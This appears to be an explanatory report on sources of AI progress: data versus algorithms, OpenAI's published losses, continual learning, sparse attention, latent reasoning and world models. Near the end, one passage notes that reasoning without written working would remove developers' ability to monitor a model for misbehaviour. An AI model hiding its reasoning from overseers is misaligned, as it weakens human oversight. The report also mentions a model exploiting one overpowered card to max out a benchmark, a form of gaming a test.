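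Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the question directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a training recipe and a text collection, both openly published, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick the web pages most likely to improve a model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different collections aren't comparable.

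With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text gave the same gain as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes gave the same gain as using 3.7 times as much. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, compared with the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied. The gains from text and recipes therefore overlapped, as those from architectural changes did in the other experiments.

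Patel and Han think research on models helped mainly by making large training runs possible, because it prevented numerical failures and got around limits on memory. A comparison of small runs that all finish can't measure that benefit. They also expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text too. Selection also has a limit, since most of the collections they tested were different subsets of the same web crawl, and people can filter a fixed stock of text only so many times.

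Their benchmarks probably favoured some collections as well. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older Reddit collection, although a chatbot trained on it would know more about law and programming. So 12.0 measures how well each collection prepares a small model for simple English questions. Data still seems to be more than a minor factor.

For this question, a better filter is close to a better algorithm, because it is a program that improves the chatbot without extra chips. Paying experts to write new text is closer to scale, because twice as much text costs about twice as much.

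Millidge himself saw the balance starting to shift from data towards algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) cites reinforcement learning, bigger architecture changes at DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a new optimiser. But it adds that reinforcement learning had begun to work only because better data had made base models good enough to find some right answers.

### Why the yearly rates disagree

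In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. A separate study of prices, which looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, found about threefold. Both are close to the 2.7 from the fitted trend, but Steven Byrnes says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this agreement is a coincidence. The trend and Amodei's guess concern the cost of training, and Byrnes thinks both are misleading, for different reasons. The price study concerns the cost of running a model, which he thinks fell mainly because of distillation, the imitation method behind DistilBERT.

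Distillation helps a developer catch up, but someone has to train the large model first. By the highest estimates, the compute needed to match an older model's abilities falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A company trying to build the world's best chatbot has no better model to distill, so it can't expect to improve that fast.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different calculation for each question. To measure the saving, its researchers took models of similar ability and looked for those that had used less compute than any before them. To measure improvement at a fixed budget, they took models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level and tracked how ability rose. They had too few models to tell whether the gains depended on scale.

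In February 2026, Anson Ho, who had led the 2024 study, guessed that software progress was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of it being between twofold and fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepted that better data might explain most of this progress, and that much of the rest might come from scaling up a few advances that work better at larger scale. He also thought that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold.

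| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | Compute for a given loss on Wikipedia and similar text, 2012–2023, including better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Gain over an LSTM as training runs grow, excluding better data |
| The same, scale-independent part only | 1.09 times | Gain that a small training run would also get |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Compute for a given score on easy benchmarks in small runs, 2019–2025 |
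| Price study | 3 times | Cost of running a model with a given ability |
| Catch-up estimates | 16–60 times | Compute to match an older model, including by imitating better ones |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 times | All software progress in 2026 |

The rows can't be averaged because they measure different things. No public study measures the quantity closest to this report's question, which is the improvement at a fixed large budget, with post-training included and no other developer to copy. Anson Ho's guess comes nearest, but its range includes both modest yearly progress and a GPT-4-sized advance every year or so.

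### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward, which outsiders had wanted for years. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss under another name, log-perplexity. In the essay, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

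The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2, on the same test | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

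This loss fell by only 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but many subscribers noticed the difference at once. Pachocki says the mathematics results also came suddenly, when OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss on the graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In those years the company's score on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled. If the graph is right, the models became much more useful while the base model's predictions barely improved.

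A flat line could also hide progress in pretraining. OpenAI may have used better methods to reach the same loss with less compute, and used the savings to lower prices. The measurement might also be wrong. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 900 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.01 per token, so a 10% improvement would look like no change. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small.

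OpenAI's own code is also a narrow test. For example, GPT-4.5's better factual knowledge would hardly help it predict the next line of a program. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Different companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same test set and tokeniser, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

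The graph doesn't show how much compute, how much text or how many parameters each model used, so nobody outside OpenAI can divide the fall in loss between algorithms and scale. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the steep improvement of 2026 to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. He doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. If OpenAI published the training compute beside each loss, others could at least estimate how far the newer models beat the older trend. To separate algorithms from scale properly, they'd need the losses of small models trained with each year's methods. OpenAI probably has these, since it used small training runs to predict GPT-4's loss.

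### Many small gains and a few large ones

Whether chatbots can improve suddenly depends more on the size of the largest single advance than on the average rate of progress. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes about 2 times, and only rarely about 10 times.

Public experiments show a similar pattern. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains, a few gave gains approaching a factor of 2, and the Transformer gave by far the largest gain at high compute. They conclude that long periods of refinement are separated by rare changes of architecture. But the decade they studied contains only one such change, which is too few to estimate how often to expect another.

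Estimates for a single advance also vary with the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain for mixture of experts, while Sanderson and colleagues use a sevenfold gain. A company might therefore announce a fivefold gain from an advance that someone else would measure as 1.5-fold.

Small gains can combine into a large one if a company saves them for a single release. Thirteen improvements of 1.2x each would multiply to more than 10x, or only about 5x if they overlapped as much as the ones in the LSTM and Transformer experiments did. To outsiders, a release that combined them would look like one breakthrough, even though no single idea accounted for the gain.

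GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times its predecessor's pretraining compute, and most people hardly noticed the difference. Users might just as easily miss a rare algorithmic advance that made pretraining ten times as efficient, if compute stayed the same. By one uncertain estimate, GPT-4 took 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, so matching that step through better pretraining methods alone would take nearly two tenfold advances at once.

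## 2025–2026: the methods now proposed as the next advance

Many of the methods researchers now propose would do more than make pretraining cheaper. They are meant to give chatbots an ability today's models lack, such as learning from their own work, or to remove a cost that limits what people can do with them. Users would be more likely to notice either change than a slightly lower loss.

### Who thinks something is missing

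In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel that researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying out ideas, and that from 2020 to 2025 companies mostly scaled up a recipe they knew would work (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a return to research, "just with big computers". Three days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

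Sutskever thinks the missing part is the ability to generalise. In his example, one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another for 100, and both do well in contests. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models are like the first student, because developers train them on huge numbers of contest problems and often choose the training tasks with benchmarks in mind. That could explain why a model that excels in tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

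Sutskever has ideas about the solution but told Patel he couldn't discuss them freely, so there is no method to assess. Investors have backed him anyway. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs that had raised $23 billion in two years, including $8 billion for Sutskever's company, SSI. Fewer than 35% of the labs had released a commercial product.

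In March 2026, Sam Altman said he thought there was another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as the Transformer was over the LSTM. Gary Marcus, who has criticised scaling for years, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and presents it as a retreat. But Altman doesn't say in the quoted words that scaling has stopped working, and he didn't claim to have found the new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small experiments than in large training runs, so an equally good successor might look unremarkable at first.

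In 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models wouldn't be enough to reach human-level AI. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He considers goals and constant learning central to any mind, but a language model stops learning once its training ends.

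Jerry Tworek's change of mind is perhaps more telling, because he had worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI and believed in it. In 2024 he thought human-level AI might arrive in 2025. By August 2026 he had left and co-founded Core Automation to look for a new architecture. He explains why in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Whenever a model fails at something new, people at the lab collect examples and retrain it, so in his view the lab is doing the learning rather than the model.

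By contrast, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that future systems could bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", according to Business Today's *No one is prepared for the consequences*. He didn't say that present methods would be enough. He also expects AI to play a growing part in its own development, and it might find new methods. The simplest case for continuing to scale, made in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, is that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and that language models may reach human-level ability before any of the alternatives is ready.

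Recent results don't settle the argument. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included the top two models on its capabilities index. LeCun could take that as a sign that current models lack something essential, while someone who trusts scaling could expect next year's models to pass.

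Most of this dispute is about human-level AI, which is much harder to achieve than a sudden, large improvement in chatbots. Current methods might eventually reach human level on their own, but a new method could still make chatbots much more useful before then.

### Why a chatbot doesn't learn from its users

Someone who teaches a chatbot how their company handles refunds may have to explain it again the next week. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) compares this to guiding a new employee over and over. With continual learning, a chatbot would keep skills and knowledge from its own experience, so it would be better at a particular person's work after six months than on the first day.

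Today's chatbots can't do this by changing their parameters, because developers fix the parameters when training ends and run the same model for everyone. If every conversation changed the shared model, one user's mistakes or secrets could turn up in another's answers, and the company would have to keep repeating its safety tests. Giving each user a separate copy would keep mistakes and secrets from spreading, but a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing only each user's changes would take far less space, so storage probably isn't the main obstacle.

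A harder problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A network with two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both parameters start at 1. It has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1). Now we train it to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Since x₂ is 0 in the new example, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the network now answers 4 to the old question.

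With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the network would answer both questions correctly, giving 3 for the new one and 2 for the old one. Training didn't reach those values because the old question was no longer in the training data. Mixing old examples with the new ones would solve the problem here, and OpenAI did something similar when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. But a chatbot that learned every day would have to retrain on a lot of old material every day, and nobody has a full list of the abilities to protect.

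### Ways to keep learning

A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn. Sutton's group developed continual backpropagation to prevent this. The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each unit in the network contributes to the output, and regularly resets a few of the least useful ones. It gives each reset unit random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's current answers.

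That is a different problem from forgetting. In the two-parameter example, both parameters are in use, so resetting idle units wouldn't protect the old answer. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and their target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. They would still need a working model to show that the cure holds at close to that size.

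Google's Nested Learning tackles forgetting more directly by letting different parts of a model learn at different speeds. To use invented numbers, one part might update its parameters every 100 tokens and another every 100,000. The fast part can pick up recent events, while the slow part preserves what has been true for a long time. An ordinary Transformer has only a context that changes with every token and parameters that never change after training.

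Google built a model called Hope on this principle and presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading research conference. The headline of a Chinese article, 新智元's *终结Transformer统治！清华姚班校友出手，剑指AI「灾难性遗忘」* (2026), announces the end of the Transformer's reign, but the experiments the article mentions covered language modelling and memory for long contexts. A model can do well on both and still be unable to learn a job from its users over several months, which is the complaint.

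Tworek wants an architecture that has its own way of learning, so that the model selects which experiences to keep and how they should change what it has already learned. He thinks both existing options fall short. Putting new information in the prompt is flexible but temporary, and retraining the model, though lasting, takes a lot of data and can damage older abilities. His company has described what its architecture should do but hasn't shown that it works.

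A model may also be able to edit its own parameters. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters, some graded maths answers and a programming workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

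The aim of continual learning is for gains to accumulate, but every session started again from the original parameters. No other group appears to have repeated the result. In a related experiment from MIT, a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, edited 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A change that small probably helped the model make better use of abilities it already had, as instruction training did for GPT-3, and is unlikely to have taught it much mathematics.

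### What notes can do instead

Chatbots can already write things down as a substitute for learning. A model can save notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session, or keep a long record of its work in its context. When the context fills up, the system replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction that can lose details.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with an experimental feature in its coding tool that reduces this loss. According to OpenAI, Astra can go back to earlier messages and tool outputs to find a requirement or test result that its notes left out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, when playing unfamiliar games, Astra chose which strategy notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely.

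Some people think better notes are most of the answer. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of Devotion AI Labs, told Tech.eu that AI systems' failure to learn from an organisation's experience comes mainly from how companies design and deploy them, and not necessarily from a limit of the architecture. His company sells software that learns how an organisation works and adds that knowledge to each prompt, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He may still be right about facts, since a note can easily record that refunds over $500 need a manager's approval. Skills, such as knowing when a customer is about to leave, are harder to write down, and many people who have them can't explain them.

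Epoch AI built a test, EBR-bench, that requires both. A model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game. It can take notes between games, and only the final games count. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes a person two to four hours.

The first results were poor. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They mostly failed at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8. The models also kept returning to similar decks, although they had plenty of practice games to try others. A written strategy guide earned them only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although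 a more detailed one later helped more.

The July result was out of date within months. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find a single trick.

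To test whether a model learns while playing, Epoch AI compares its best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. A high score alone could mean that the model was good from the start. In July the difference between the two scores was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

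None of these models changed its parameters while playing. They improved by taking better notes, and that ability came with ordinary new releases. So part of the complaint about forgetful chatbots may go away gradually, without a breakthrough, though it is unclear how large a part. Outside auditors found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors also found that the test may understate what models could learn with better tools. Extending the run from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference, but Epoch AI dropped that experiment before reporting Opus 5.5's gain.

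ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found faster progress on a wider range of work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* has 134 tasks, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours while getting feedback. The speed at which agents improve during a task has roughly doubled every three months across model generations, which would be a sixteenfold increase in a year. ByteDance designed the test, also develops models, and has published only 51 of the tasks, so the trend needs an outside check. The trend also concerns learning within one long task, and doesn't show how much a chatbot retains between sessions.

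If someone solved continual learning, users might not notice a sudden improvement. The chatbot would be no better than its predecessor on release day, and would surpass it only as it gained experience with each person. Public excitement could come well after the technical advance, as it did with the Transformer.

### Cheaper attention

People also complain that chatbots lose track of long documents, or that they are too expensive to use on a whole archive. The expense comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 100 million comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about a trillion.

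Most of those comparisons hardly affect the result, so sparse attention skips most of them. Its accuracy depends on which ones it skips. In the earlier example with "it", the model gave "cat" a weight of 0.665, "mat" 0.245 and "because" only 0.090. If it skips "because" and shares the weight between the other two, the new vector for "it" is (7.31, 2.69), very close to the original (6.83, 2.63). But if it skips "cat" instead, the vector becomes (0.54, 7.85), and the model will read the sentence as if the mat were hungry.

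DeepSeek released a model in late 2025 that makes this choice with a small component called an indexer. For each token, the indexer scores every earlier token, using little compute, and the model then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring ones. The business publication Verdict reports that DeepSeek roughly halved its prices as a result and that, according to the company, the model lost little quality.

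The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims that its method of choosing tokens needs computation that grows only in proportion to the length. The table shows why that would matter for very long texts. Its three assumptions are invented for illustration: full attention runs on 2,000 tokens at a time, the indexer's comparisons take a fiftieth as much computation as full ones, and Subquadratic's selection takes none.

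| Length of text | Saving with a DeepSeek-style indexer | Saving if selection is free |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 25 times | 50 times |
| 1 million tokens | 45 times | 500 times |
| 12 million tokens | 50 times | 6,000 times |

With the indexer, the saving in computation is at most fiftyfold, however long the text. For a text of ordinary length, the two methods need about the same amount of computation.

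Subquadratic announced its model as a new class of language model. A former OpenAI researcher replied that it was almost certainly an existing open model with sparse attention added through further training, and the company has since conceded that it didn't train the model from scratch. This weakens the claim to a new class of model more than the technical claim, because a good attention method would also be valuable in another developer's model. Appen, a data company, tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 and 12 million tokens and coding scores close to those of leading models. But nobody outside the company has verified that the selection step avoids quadratic growth.

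Retrieval is also the easier part of reading. A model that can find one sentence in 12 million tokens may still miss a contradiction between two contracts thousands of pages apart.

If the claims hold up, very long contexts could stand in for some kinds of continual learning. Someone who exchanges 10,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would take more than three years to fill a 12-million-token context. But at GPT-5's launch price for input tokens, rereading all of it would cost $15 per question, unless the company could reuse its earlier processing. Verdict's columnist expects developers to quietly add sparse attention to ordinary Transformers. That seems likely, and most users would then notice lower prices or higher limits rather than a different kind of chatbot.

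### Reasoning without words

Reasoning models can be slow and expensive because they write out their working one token at a time. Rohan Anil, who co-founded Core Automation with Tworek after working on pretraining for Google's Gemini models, regards writing out the working as a patch for a weakness in the Transformer. A typical model has between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, so if a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to continue the work in writing.

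Each token in those written steps also carries little information. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 is 16.6), while the vector inside the model contains thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds that vector directly back into the network and turns only the final answer into words.

Pathway, an AI company, has published one of the most striking recent examples. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model with only 150 million parameters that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The model first reads the examples one by one and updates a memory, S:

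Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Dₜ is the latest example, and U is the part of the network that combines it with what the memory already holds. The model then turns the new grid into a working state, H, and improves that state repeatedly before it produces an answer:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

Running F more times gives the model more reasoning steps without making it generate more words. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, so it doesn't retain the rule it learns for one puzzle when it moves to the next.

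BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each. The best chatbots do far better, but BDH-CQ took only about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on a single chip, which Engdahl and colleagues price at $0.0007. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% on its low setting, at about 57 times the cost, or about 11 times after OpenAI cut its prices.

Even the smaller ratio probably overstates BDH-CQ's cost advantage. Pathway counted only the rent for the chip, while OpenAI's price also has to cover other costs and any profit. Luna is also a general chatbot, whereas Pathway trained BDH-CQ on a large collection of similar puzzles, and specialized models are usually cheaper to run. The headline of Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* compares BDH-CQ's cost with that of "a leading OpenAI model", which could give readers the impression that BDH-CQ had matched OpenAI's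 best.

Tests with new puzzles give a better idea of how well the model reasons. Engdahl and colleagues showed it examples of two, three or four bars being sorted by height, then asked it to sort more. It was almost perfect with five bars, but solved 29 of 36 puzzles with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, adding one example with eight bars raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. On simpler rules, such as extending a line to the edge of the grid, it made no mistakes, even at distances well beyond those in the examples. So it can apply some rules beyond the range of its examples, but it hadn't learned a way of sorting that works for any number of bars.

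Engdahl and colleagues also report that the model solved about 60% of the tasks in ConceptARC, another puzzle collection. They list ConceptARC among the sources of their training data, so the score may partly reflect that training.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Pathway and its partners. The auditors are among the paper's co-authors, although the paper describes their audit as independent. They confirmed the 29.5% score on the public puzzles but had no access to the model's parameters. Pathway keeps the exact update rules, dimensions and training recipe secret, so other researchers can't rebuild the model to see which part of the design matters.

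Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that developers have glued chain-of-thought onto the Transformer and that reasoning shouldn't have to be in language. She may be right about grids, but for a chatbot the method would have to work on questions asked in language, at a much larger size, and still be cheaper than writing the steps out. BDH-CQ hasn't been tested under those conditions. If it succeeded, users would no longer have to wait for long reasoning or pay for it.

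With latent reasoning, users would have no written working to show them where a calculation went wrong, and developers would have none to check for signs that a model is misbehaving. Pachocki has warned that this kind of monitoring is already becoming less dependable.

### World models and learning from experience

A chatbot can write a convincing plan that fails at the third step. Advocates of world models think this happens because language models learn from descriptions of events and have a poor grasp of cause and effect. A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. A chatbot with a good one could test a plan internally and find the problem before giving its advice.

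LeCun's design is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network turns an input, such as a frame of video, into a list of numbers. Another predicts the list for a later frame, and training reduces the gap between the predicted and actual lists. A system that predicted every pixel would use much of its capacity on details like the movement of leaves on a tree, while JEPA can leave the leaves out of its list and still track a passing car. Training needs a safeguard because the first network could otherwise make prediction trivially easy by producing the same list for every frame.

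To plan, the system predicts the result of several possible actions and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. This quickly gets difficult as plans get longer, because five possible actions at each step allow 25 two-step plans but almost 10 million ten-step plans. People avoid the problem by planning in large steps first, such as "fly to Rome", and working out the details later. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to build systems that plan in a similar way.

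In the best result that Transformer's article cites, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. World models also produce realistic images and help train self-driving cars, but according to the article, planning with them still works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

Sutton proposes agents that learn from experience, with as little human-made data as possible. They would act, see what happens and keep adjusting. He and Javed call synthetic data, which models generate for training, "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complicated than any simulator.

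An agent that acts for a long time needs some way to judge how it's doing before the end. Reinforcement learning can supply this with a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the present situation. Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to learn one, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. In its simplest form, leaving out any reward along the way, the rule is

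new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 30%. If α is 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 57%, without waiting for the game to end.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such a signal, so a bad step in a solution that reached the right answer got the same credit as the good steps. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he told Patel that anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly. By his account, they would save compute but not fix the weakness he considers most important, that models generalise much worse than people.

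Self-driving cars show how large that weakness can be. Florida requires a teenager to practise for 50 hours before getting a driving licence, which is about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still sometimes drive in circles. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and may owe some of their ability to evolution. But it does show that learning from experience is not enough unless the system learns a lot from each experience, and nobody has published a method that comes close to people at this.

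There is even less evidence that a world model would make a better chatbot. Most of what people ask chatbots to plan, such as a product launch or a difficult conversation with a landlord, doesn't look like video of moving objects. LeCun's supporters think a model of cause and effect could extend to such abstract situations, but a robot's ability to pick up an unfamiliar cup is weak evidence for that. Ordinary language models also keep getting better at long tasks, so a world model would have to outperform the chatbots available when it's ready.

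## What a breakthrough would look like, and how to check a claim of one

GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how big an advance has to be before the public notices it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. Developers have increased the compute for leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, another 68-fold increase takes

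ln 68 / ln 5 ≈ 2.6 years

Better software shortens the wait. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Sevilla estimated software progress at roughly threefold a year. Multiplying five by three gives 15-fold a year, at which rate the same gain takes about 1.6 years. The table shows this calculation for the sizes of advance that Dario Amodei described as common (1.2 times), medium (2 times) and rare (10 times).

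| Gain from one advance | Time for compute growth alone to match it | Time with software progress as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 68 times | 31 months | 19 months |

Users would hardly notice a twofold advance, which is worth about three months of normal progress. A tenfold advance is worth ten months. If a company released it with six months of ordinary improvements, effective compute would rise about 39-fold (10 × √15), most of the way to 68-fold.

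The target of 68 could be too low, because it leaves out the better methods that OpenAI developed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If those methods also improved threefold a year for 33 months, they added a factor of about 20, and the whole step was closer to 1,400-fold. The target could also be too high, because most users compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and that step was smaller by an unknown amount.

Equal compute doesn't mean equal usefulness either. InstructGPT easily beat GPT-3 with less than 2% more compute, while GPT-4.5's extra pretraining made little impression. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scores 150 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scores 147, though GPT-5 took less than a seventh as much compute (an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²⁶). Both compute figures are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for compute to be a reliable guide to which chatbot is better.

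### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends in the history of technology, including ship size, bridge spans and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. Those jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend, but only 1.4% of new data points.

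These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they started with about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. The old data are also patchy, and they had to judge whether each earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out.

The bigger problem for chatbots is that the survey counted only jumps of at least ten years. If GPT-4's 68-fold gain had come overnight, it would have been 2.6 years ahead of the compute trend, too little to count. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, contained a ten-year jump, but one chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of its trend, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls eye-catching. A trend can therefore be smooth by the survey's standard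 and still contain a jump that users would notice, so we can't use the 32% to estimate how often to expect another GPT-4.

The survey is more useful for working out where to look. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. A chatbot that can suddenly read 12 million tokens might also be underused if few people have that much to read.

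Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on the task. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship needed over a week to cross, but it would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps come from steady progress that passes a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. One did so in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. An alternative to today's chatbots could likewise improve for years without attracting users, then overtake today's chatbots once it can hold a conversation.

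### The same quality for much less money

A breakthrough could take at least three forms.

| Form | What users notice | Prices | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, much cheaper | Higher limits and better free versions | A sudden fall, well beyond the usual trend | Same scores at a lower cost per task |
| Steeper scaling curve | Little at first, then a growing lead for one company's larger models | Little change | More points for each tenfold increase in compute |
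| New ability | The chatbot finishes tasks it used to fail | Possibly higher | A jump on tests where larger old models had made no progress |

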